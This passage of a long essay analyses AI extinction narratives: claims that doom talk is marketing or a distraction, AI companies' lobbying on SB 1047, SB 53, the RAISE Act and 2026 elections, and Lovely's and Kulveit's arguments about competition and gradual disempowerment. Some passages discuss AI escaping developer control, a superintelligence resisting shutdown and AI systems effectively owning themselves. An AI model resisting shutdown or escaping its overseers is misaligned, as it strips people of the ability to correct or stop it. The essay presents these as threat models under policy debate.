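where b measures how strongly the share normally moves with the market. They estimate b from a long run of past prices, and Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement. Suppose the rise was unusual all the same. Investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was formidable, which is what Seymour and Serazio would expect. They may equally have liked the prospect of spending less on computing for six weeks, or thought that a company which restrained itself was less likely to provoke the government. An experiment could separate these. Researchers could show professional investors the same prospectus with and without the sentence on existential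 risk, and ask what they would pay.

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Critics who call extinction warnings a sales pitch usually also say that the warnings keep people from noticing what AI is doing now. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), published six days after Coxon's post, Natasha Lennard objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption invites the public to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) adds that the threat misdirects both opposition and regulation. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), points to fields such as health care and war, where exaggerated claims have encouraged people to use AI before it is ready.

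The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various risks.

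The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In all three experiments, participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about extinction, which fits the low rank of superintelligence in Clearer Thinking's survey.

This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline drives other worries out of a reader's mind, but weaker evidence about how newspapers and legislatures divide their attention. Participants could rate every risk as very worrying, whereas a congressional committee that spends the autumn on superintelligence can't spend the same weeks on facial recognition. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to only a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Counting the hearings and bills on each harm before and after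 September 2026 could test the political version of the charge. The articles by Lennard and Marcetic are slight evidence against it, since editors published these pieces about data centres and war within about two weeks of Coxon's post, in response to the alarm he had raised.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues also examine this charge, which they call the Distraction Argument. For the argument to work, attention to extinction must reduce attention to present harms, the lost attention must be the kind that would have led somebody to act, and the loss must outweigh whatever people gain by preparing for a catastrophe. The last condition depends on how likely the catastrophe is, so critics who call doom a distraction have already assumed that the danger is small, and they need an independent argument for that. Likewise, anyone who dismisses concerns about biased software because extinction would be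 worse needs to show that extinction is likely enough to matter.

The claim that extinction warnings distract from other problems is also awkward to combine with the claim that they sell AI. Warnings are a poor way to avoid scrutiny if they attract inspectors. In November, Amodei asked for outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to AI companies, which they could use to investigate much besides extinction risk. He may have asked for this because he didn't expect to get it.

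### What employers gain

In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer, who are on Seymour's side of politics, object to the whole approach. They define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, and they count describing warnings of doom as advertising among the attempts to deflate it. They agree that there is plenty of hype, but argue that exposing it settles only the technical question of whether the tool works, when people use AI for political and economic projects that may not need it to work well.

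One of their examples is the American government's use of AI to search social media for foreign students whose visas it might cancel. The software makes mistakes, but if the aim is to frighten people into silence, mistakes help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. The system's users would then not want to correct the errors that critics find.

Their economic example concerns wages. When a company announces that AI will soon do some office job, investors and corporate customers hear a sales pitch, but workers, Blix and Glimmer write, are "the target of the threat". Employers deliver a similar message in compulsory meetings against trade unions, where they tell staff to lower their expectations because someone else could do their work. The substitute need not be as good. Cheap furniture and fast fashion took over their markets by being somewhat worse and much cheaper, and Blix and Glimmer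 expect the same of AI-assisted therapy, tutoring and programming.

If they are right, employers profit most from warnings that AI will replace workers, and little from warnings about extinction. A manager who wants to hold down pay can use the news that a chatbot can draft contracts, but the news that everyone may die doesn't help him. Critics who concentrate on doom as advertising may therefore be examining the less profitable message.

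Blix and Glimmer go too far, though, in treating exaggeration as almost irrelevant to workers. Suppose a law firm values a paralegal's research at $600 and pays her $500, which leaves the firm $100 better off. An AI version is worth only $300 to the firm but costs $50, which leaves it $250 better off. To keep the work, the paralegal has to drop her price to $350, even without any exaggeration. If a salesman then persuades the firm that the AI version is worth $400, she has to drop to $250. She has now lost $250, of which $150 is due to the AI's real abilities and $100 to the salesman's exaggeration. Exposing the exaggeration would win back the $100, which would probably matter to her even though most of the loss would remain.

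## What AI companies lobbied for, from SB 1047 to the 2026 elections

When a legislature considers an AI bill, AI companies have to say what they want from it. If fear of extinction serves these companies, they would be expected to support laws based on it, or at least laws that burden their smaller rivals more than themselves. Legislators in California, New York and Washington have drafted several such bills since 2023.

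Some versions of the claim that doom warnings are useful to AI companies are easier to test against the lobbying record than others. Someone who thinks, like Serazio, that warnings impress investors might expect a company to warn loudly and then fight any rule. But some investors and officials make a more specific charge, that companies spread fear to get such rules passed.

### Baptists, bootleggers and regulatory capture

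In June 2023, a week after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, Andreessen (2023) published *Why AI Will Save the World*. He told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). The essay borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's observation that regulation often has two kinds of supporter. Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they believed that drink ruined lives, while bootleggers profited because the ban closed down their legal competitors. Andreessen thinks AI has sincere Baptists too, but that they give cover to chief executives who want the government to protect a few approved suppliers from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone can download and modify.

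Economists call the outcome he fears regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because the state can keep out new competitors, which companies can't do themselves. Suppose a safety programme costs $5 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and a quarter of revenue for one that takes in $20 million. The big company might gladly pay to be rid of the small one. It loses this advantage if the law exempts small companies, so the size thresholds are the first place to look for capture.

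On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to Jack Clark's essay on appropriate fear, which describes AI systems as something their makers can't fully explain. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman supported him (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

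The accusers also have money at stake. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in the start-ups that a protected supplier would shut out. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that executives of his firm are among the directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group. A financial interest doesn't make either man wrong, and the same is true of people who warn about AI.

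### The state laws and their thresholds

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced California's SB 1047 in 2024. It was the first American bill that proposed making companies legally responsible for preventing AI catastrophes. New York's RAISE Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, took the same approach. California's SB 53, also by Wiener, relied more on requiring companies to publish what they were doing. An "operation" in the table is a single calculation during training, and when legislators chose the number 10²⁶, almost no company could afford that many.

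| Law | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (2024) | Those training a model with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Safety plan, means of shutting the model down, yearly outside audit, incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 53 (2025) | Those using over 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days |
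| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it (June 2025) | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Safety plan, no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm, incident reports within 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, as later amended | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much as in SB 53, but with incident reports within 72 hours |

The doom narrative directly influenced these texts. SB 53, for example, requires companies to plan for catastrophic risks that include a model escaping its developer's control or helping with biological weapons. Any AI company that wanted laws based on fear of runaway machines therefore had legislation it could support.

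Most of the companies opposed SB 1047, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that national security was a federal matter. Supporters included Hinton, Bengio, the actors' union and more than a hundred employees of leading AI companies, some of which opposed the bill. Elon Musk also supported it, although he had founded an AI company, xAI, the year before. Anthropic first asked for changes that would have prevented the state from suing before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted some of them, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

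That objection is the reverse of Andreessen's. Hardly any start-up came near the bill's threshold of $100 million to train one model, and a start-up that can spend that much is not small. Andreessen Horowitz had a better argument about indirect effects. Many start-ups build on open models that Meta and others give away. The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, which a company can't do once thousands of strangers have copied them. An amendment limited that duty to copies under the developer's control, but Meta might still have stopped releasing models if it feared being sued over what strangers did with them. Start-ups would then have had to rent models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill could have led to regulatory capture in this way, though OpenAI, which stood to gain, lobbied against it.

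Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI had asked him to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of California's. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs conceded that the law made some allowance for start-ups, but said it might still drive them out of the market and entrench the biggest companies. It's hard to see how the revenue threshold could do that. A company is exempt from the heaviest duties until its revenue reaches $500 million, and if compliance then cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of its revenue.

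In June 2025, Clark complained that the RAISE Act was too broad and that its multi-million-dollar fines might endanger smaller companies. A company that wanted to crush small rivals would have had no reason to complain about that, though he may have cited small companies because they were a more sympathetic example than his own. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the law when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after she and the legislature had agreed to bring it closer to SB 53.

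### Overriding the states

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all wanted some form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the ten-year ban and asked for a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

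Preemption is the best evidence for Sacks's version of the charge. Complying with fifty different state laws would cost a start-up proportionally more than a company with a large legal department, so a company trying to hold back start-ups should want the states to keep legislating. Anthropic did defend the states' freedom to do so. But it objected to overriding state laws with nothing in their place, and it said throughout that it would prefer a single federal standard, which would remove the burden Sacks complained of.

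In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of a federal AI law, the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the bargain, in which states would give up laws on AI development for three years and OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year. Trade unions and consumer advocates objected. A safety group also objected because it thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

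In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft, with Trahan among its sponsors. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

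### The money in the 2026 elections

Before the midterm elections, AI executives and investors funded opposing super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes these donors as "Big AI", a small group that gave over $180 million to get the policies it preferred. This is a fair complaint about how much rich donors can spend, but it obscures the fact that they were trying to defeat one another.

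The super PAC network Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Meta funded its own super PACs for state elections.

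The other network, Public First, wants binding rules for the most advanced AI. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), an election guide by the head of the Higher Ground Institute, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Anthropic required that its donations to the non-profit not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, and Anthropic researchers gave to its super PACs.

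The two networks fought hardest over Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. According to Stan, it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". By Gage's count, the network lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. But in Florida's 25th district, its candidate, Jared Moskowitz, beat Scott Singer, whom Public First supported.

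Public First's Democratic candidates won, including Wiener, who wrote both California bills and will go to Congress, but most of its Republican candidates lost. By Gage's count, groups close to the industry's position spent $27.9 million for or against candidates, and groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million. The second figure includes spending by Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers and teachers' unions fund, and Tomorrow Together, which Democratic campaigners run. Gage says these two groups think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself, which is close to Chiang's view. Between them they campaigned against ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost.

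None of this proves that fear of AI won votes. Democrats gained more than forty House seats, and nine of those ten losers were Republicans. Networks can also improve their record by backing candidates who would have won anyway, as White (2026) describes in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Voters had other reasons to dislike the industry, since they voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, even though they write for the Center for AI Safety, which would have liked to claim a victory. The Center's political arm helped to sponsor SB 1047.

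The advertisements often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that one AI-funded group praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another ad praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The donors' aims matter more to the usefulness claim than who won, and the largest donors from the investment world paid to stop the laws inspired by fear of AI.

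### The predictions, firm by firm

Critics who call talk of AI danger a sales pitch predict that companies will drop it once it brings binding rules, and OpenAI comes closest to fitting that prediction. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. A year later the company opposed SB 1047, which required no licence. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. He may have sincerely changed his mind about licensing, and by 2025 OpenAI also faced stronger competition and a government hostile to regulation. Either way, the record counts against Andreessen's bootlegger theory, which holds that AI executives seek regulation to shield their companies from competition. Altman had said even in 2023 that the rules should spare smaller companies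 and open-source projects, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even though the bill would have burdened its largest rivals in open models.

Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 and wanted to limit the states' power, as expected of companies that see safety laws as a cost. Google DeepMind's head had signed the statement on extinction, but Meta's leaders had mostly played the danger down, so Meta's lobbying matched what they said. Andreessen Horowitz was even more consistent, since Andreessen denies the danger, opposes the laws and pays to defeat the people who write them.

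Elon Musk's support for SB 1047 is hard to classify as sincere or self-interested. He had warned about AI for a decade before the bill, which makes his support look sincere. But his company xAI was a latecomer in 2024, and a law that slowed the leading companies might have helped it catch up.

Anthropic was the only AI company that both spread warnings of AI doom and regularly supported laws based on them. The regulatory capture theory doesn't fully fit even Anthropic, because the laws the company endorsed put few requirements on small companies and applied to Anthropic itself.

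These divisions also matter for critics who attribute the doom narrative to the interests of capital in general. Investors in start-ups, makers of open models and sellers of closed ones wanted different laws, and OpenAI's president funded one network while some of its researchers gave money to the other side. Blix and Glimmer could answer that capital consists of competing firms that have never needed to agree on anything except profit. That is reasonable, but then we can't predict from the interests of capital who will warn of extinction, because one company issued warnings and another ridiculed them under the same pressure for profit.

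### Concern or advantage at Anthropic

Anthropic's support for regulation could be commercial even if small rivals have nothing to fear from it. A law costs a company only what it has to do beyond its existing practice:

extra cost = cost of what the law requires − cost of what the company already does.

If Anthropic already spent $30 million a year on testing and safety reports and a large rival spent $10 million, a law requiring $30 million of such work would cost Anthropic nothing extra and the rival another $20 million. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law required what it and several other companies were already doing, so the endorsement committed it to little new spending. The endorsement also reassures customers who choose Anthropic for its caution, and a mild law may prevent a harsh one.

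A sincere company would have supported SB 53 too, since it would want its competitors to take the same precautions. The size of Anthropic's donations does not settle whether it was sincere either, because forty million dollars is less than 0.003 per cent of the company's reported value at its share offering. Sacks's hostility may have hurt Anthropic more, because few companies want an enemy in the White House, but Anthropic might have accepted that in exchange for a reputation for caution.

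Anthropic's position on laws that go well beyond its own practice would be better evidence of its motives. If Anthropic spent $30 million on safety work and a rival spent $10 million, a law requiring $100 million would add $70 million to Anthropic's costs and $90 million to the rival's. The $20 million difference is the same as under a law requiring only $30 million, so a company interested only in advantage would have no reason to want the tougher law. A company that believed in the danger might want it anyway.

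By this test the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047 and gave the amended bill only lukewarm support. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei asked for compulsory testing and a power to block models, which goes further than any of the state laws, but publishing an essay required no sacrifice. Public First spent heavily to support Bores, whose original bill Clark had thought too broad. That suggests the network cares about more than Anthropic's preferred wording, though it also had a tactical reason, since letting Leading the Future punish one legislator unopposed would have frightened the others. Anthropic's private records would also help. If they estimated what a bill would cost its competitors and hardly mentioned accidents, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

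The Congress that meets in January 2027 may provide a better test of Anthropic's motives. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months, requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models, though Trump would still have to sign it. Hashim also thinks strict liability is now possible. Under that rule a developer pays for the harm its model causes however careful it was, so Anthropic's existing precautions would save it money only if they prevented accidents. If Anthropic lobbied for strict liability, commercial advantage would be a less convincing explanation, unless it expected its models to cause much less harm than its rivals'. If Anthropic lobbied against it, the company might still be sincere, because many people who fear AI think other rules would work better, but it would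 have to explain which ones and accept some that cost it money.

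## Garrison Lovely and the view that capital makes the danger real

The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks competition between AI companies is a good reason to be afraid of AI. A company can sincerely want strict safety laws and still rush out its next model because its rivals are rushing too. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for Jacobin, Lovely (2024) takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone, and also accepts much of the left's case against capitalism. He ends by calling the conflict "capitalism versus humanity".

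### The race and the off switch

A company that spends an extra year finding out how its AI systems work may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Lovely also expects competition to make companies hand more and more decisions to these systems as they improve.

Google, for example, declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in 2023 it hurried out a chatbot called Bard, which its own employees had described as "a pathological liar". This is evidence that companies hurry, but not that hurrying leads to disaster, since Bard did no great harm.

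The other example is OpenAI, which had a non-profit board with a legal duty to humanity instead of to investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and the entire staff. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. The staff also had money at stake, because the dismissal had disrupted a sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Later reporting, which Lovely acknowledges, found that the board had acted because it distrusted Altman, not because of an immediate worry about safety. Investors therefore didn't overrule a safety decision, but the board couldn't keep Altman out even though it had the formal power to remove him.

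Lovely uses the same reasoning against the claim that someone could always unplug a dangerous AI. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and he thinks it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about medicine and logistics. An organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Fallback systems, and staff who still know how to do the work, would make it easier to stop.

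MIRI expects a superintelligence to resist being switched off. In this version its owners and customers resist instead, so the argument doesn't require the machine to have goals of its own. The comparison with the stock exchange is less discouraging than it sounds, because the New York exchange closed for about four months when the First World War began and for several days after the attacks of September 2001. People do shut down valuable things when the emergency is obvious, so much depends on whether an AI emergency would be obvious in time.

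### Capital as a cause of the danger

Chiang, Blix and Glimmer think that people who talk about runaway AI really have capital in mind. Lovely thinks they mean AI itself, and that capital is one of the reasons it is dangerous. If a mine owner saves money on ventilation and the miners fear an explosion, the owner's greed explains why the mine is dangerous, but the miners are still afraid of the explosion. Telling them that they really fear the owner would not make them safer.

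On Lovely's view, reckless companies make the fear of AI more reasonable, whereas they would help to explain it away if it were a disguised fear of companies. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research group on AI policy, told him that anyone worried about capitalism today should be "even more worried" about an economy run by AI systems trained to maximise profit.

Capital's share of the danger depends on the technology. Suppose a developer has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of its system if it takes all the time it needs, and a 10 per cent chance if it is racing competitors. Competition then accounts for eight of the ten percentage points, and a critic of capitalism could fairly blame it for most of the danger, but ending the competition would still leave a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the chances were instead 80 and 90 per cent, which is closer to MIRI's view, competition would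 account for a much smaller share of the danger.

The slogan "capitalism versus humanity" also leaves out governments. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. A defender of the slogan can reply that governments have to weigh wealth and power against stability and public support, whereas a company can leave most of the risk to others. That reply is fair for elected governments in peacetime but weaker for governments in an arms race.

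Lovely's 2026 book, *Obsolete*, gives this more attention. In *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, he divides the problem into four layers. Engineers have to get machines to do what people want, and people have to want the right things. Unless the law restrains them, competing companies will make their systems safe only to the extent that it helps them compete. Finally, fear of foreign rivals drives countries into a race. Lovely now treats capitalism as one cause among several, a position that is easier to defend than the slogan.

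Lovely discloses that he once received a grant from a fund partly financed by Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety groups, though the grant paid for work on a news site about New York politics. He also has a book to sell. Readers can check most of his argument about competition without trusting him, but they can't check the private remarks he quotes from unnamed employees.

### When institutions stop needing people

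In his Jacobin article, Lovely describes the AI Objectives Institute, which studies both capitalism and AI as systems that pursue the wrong goals. Its president, Deger Turan, went on to co-write a more detailed account of how economic pressure could disempower humanity. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without a rebellion by machines or a sudden leap in their abilities. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

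1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy.
2. They also serve people because they can't work without them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
3. AI that does this work better and more cheaply removes the need.
4. Firms and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't.
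5. People who are no longer needed have less money and less bargaining power, so their deliberate choices count for less as well. A loss of influence over the economy weakens their influence over the state, and the reverse.
6. In the end people can't command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps can't even secure what they need to live.

The second step matters most, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without human labour. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. A coffee shop's customers have money to spend mainly because someone needs their work. Governments need people too, and this restrains them. A dictator who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but autonomous weapons might not refuse.

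Kulveit and colleagues find a partial precedent in rentier states, whose governments are funded by income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits over AI, builds on the same comparison in *Extinction-level capitalism*. He claims that AI will endanger democracy if it works exactly as intended, without anyone acting maliciously. In 2023 the United States government raised 84 per cent of its revenue from income and payroll taxes. A government funded by its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and it would lose much of that reason if a few AI companies supplied the money instead.

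Butterick draws on the theorist Langdon Winner to explain how a useful machine can have political effects. In the 1950s, engineers at a Californian university developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than small growers could afford. Because the machine worked so well, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

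Butterick then grants the AI companies their most attractive promise, that everyone will be materially better off, and argues that this could make things worse. He expects the companies to provide what he calls "goodies" directly, perhaps including food and health care, as mining companies once did in company towns. The US constitution stops the government from cutting off people's unemployment benefits for criticising it, but a private company could cut off its critics. Butterick thinks companies are more likely to hand out these benefits themselves than the government is to tax them and provide the benefits, because he finds it "inconceivable" that the companies would consent to high taxes. This is the weakest part of his case, because companies already pay many taxes they never consented to.

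Oil states are mixed evidence. The Gulf monarchies fit the theory in that they give their citizens housing, health care and public jobs but no democratic say, but they were never democracies. Butterick therefore relies on Venezuela, which was a democracy until Hugo Chávez and his successor used oil money to entrench themselves. But Venezuela had depended on oil throughout its four democratic decades. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Butterick says oil has harmed even Norway, through less disciplined public spending and high dropout rates, but these problems are small compared with losing democracy. The comparison suggests that democracy is in danger when a state doesn't need its citizens' labour, and that strong institutions can protect it. It can't show what would happen if machines also replaced the police and civil servants, because even oil states need people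 for those jobs.

Disempowering workers is also different from disempowering humanity. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich for a long time through shares or state benefits. In that case somebody still owns the machines, and a Marxist would say that workers have lost power to owners, not that humans have lost it to AI. They reply that owners would lose control as well, since a firm that waits for human approval will be slower than one that doesn't. That is plausible for everyday decisions, but today's shareholders make hardly any of those and can still replace a company's board. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways shareholders might lose that power too, such as AI systems that in effect own themselves, but offer little evidence that they would.

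### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) complains that the public is strangely passive in such forecasts and that they contain only feedback that makes matters worse. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly over AI. Jedlička expects the people AI harms to organise against the people who depend on it for their living, and he thinks today's opponents may organise better than weavers did because many are skilled professionals. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, since Europe protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese state controls its companies more tightly.

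His most original idea is the "social singularity", a break in the course of society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI. It may happen before the AI arrives. In his view, if the doom narrative convinces enough people that such a machine is coming, they may stop it from being built. Belief can also change the outcome in banking, where customers who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

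Jedlička's opponents say more about resistance than he claims. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and regulation, and give reasons to expect each to weaken. Jedlička's historical examples also support their case more than he acknowledges. The machine-breakers mostly lost, and a strike hurts an employer only as long as the employer needs the strikers. Butterick similarly argues that workers won better treatment in the decades after the late nineteenth century because industry could not do without them.

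The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Jedlička may well be right if people resist while employers and governments still need them, and recent local votes against data centres suggest that some already are resisting. People will have much less to bargain with if they wait until machines can do nearly everything. Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order.

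### The quarrel on the left

Left-wing movements have long organised resistance of this kind, but some of their writers doubt that AI is significant. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that left-wing intellectuals have "largely refused to engage seriously" with it. The article quotes several left-leaning magazines that describe language models as mere predictors of the next word. One of them, n+1, predicted in autumn 2025 that AI progress would stall, but it did not.

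Transformer answers that predicting the next word is simple to describe but may require very complicated machinery, because a system that must predict text on every subject may need to represent a good deal of the world. It traces the dismissive view to the linguist Emily Bender, who holds that a model trained only on text cannot "in principle" learn meaning. If that is true in principle, no test result could count against it, but then it is a claim about what the word "meaning" covers, and an office worker can't learn from it whether the software will take over her job.

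The article also finds a contradiction in the common complaint that bosses are replacing workers with software that can't do the work. The complaint isn't quite contradictory, since bosses can make expensive mistakes, and Blix and Glimmer point out that a poor substitute can still push down wages. But it no longer describes current AI well. Jacobin's September 2026 review of *Obsolete*, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, opens with a software engineer whose colleagues respond to every hard problem by asking why he doesn't give it to Claude. Claude usually solves the problem within minutes, and he minds that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority.

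Transformer's charge fits some magazines and academics better than the left as a whole. The article lists exceptions, including Senator Bernie Sanders and the policy writer Matt Bruenig. Bruenig blames the left's distrust partly on the technology industry's earlier enthusiasm for cryptocurrency, which he thinks is useless for production. The article opens with Joshua Achiam, who worked for OpenAI, complaining that the left had "completely abdicated". A historian who commented on the article wrote that humanities scholars worry less about whether chatbots work than about what they do to education.

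Cory Doctorow is the article's most prominent target, and he has since published a book on the subject, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026). A centaur, in his terms, is a person whom a machine assists, and a reverse centaur is a person who has to assist a machine, such as a warehouse worker who keeps to a pace set by software. ICWA's review *Who serves whom?* sums up the book's message as saying that technology should help humans and not the other way round. Doctorow argues that companies exaggerate what AI can do to keep their share prices up, and he treats the danger of extinction as a distraction at best and a marketing ploy at worst. He thinks more chips and data will no more turn a word-guessing program into a conscious superintelligence than a horse will give birth to a locomotive.

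People who work on AI safety reply that a machine, like a virus, can be dangerous without being conscious. Doctorow can't easily deny this, because he has suggested that the heads of companies don't really control them, and he doesn't suppose that a company has a mind. His evidence about share prices is a reason to distrust what executives say, but it doesn't show what AI systems will be able to do in ten years. To rule out the danger, he would have to show which step in the argument for doom fails, and comparing AI with a horse doesn't do that.

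The better reply is that Doctorow's reverse centaurs support the case for worrying. A worker who only carries out a program's instructions, or who must check more of its output than anyone could read, has already lost some control to it. If enough workplaces run this way, people forget how to manage without the software, and switching it off becomes harder. Doctorow describes the early stages of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but denies that it could end in catastrophe.

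### What Blix and Glimmer could answer

Someone who thinks fear of AI is really fear of capital could say that this line of argument proves them right. Lovely repeatedly traces the danger to companies, and Butterick says outright that AI's principal function is to concentrate capital. This person might add that without the profit motive, nothing about AI would be frightening.

That last sentence, however, is a prediction about machines, and nobody can establish it by interpreting a story. It would be true only if developers under no commercial pressure could reliably control what they built. MIRI denies that they could, and Kulveit and colleagues add that governments would be as tempted as companies to replace people. A critic who says that capital makes AI dangerous also accepts that AI is dangerous. Blix and Glimmer set out to deny that when they called AI a set of useful tools.

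Blix and Glimmer's argument is stronger when applied to gradual disempowerment. People who worry about that future fear an economy that no longer needs them, which is very close to what Blix and Glimmer say everyone fears. But these people say so openly, so the substitution claim loses what made it interesting, which was the idea that people had mistaken the object of their fear.

Blix and Glimmer could also give up the claim about danger and keep the one about why the story of a runaway machine is popular. Perhaps competition does make AI dangerous, and the story spreads because it reminds people of their working lives. This position is reasonable, but it gives nobody a reason to stop worrying about AI.

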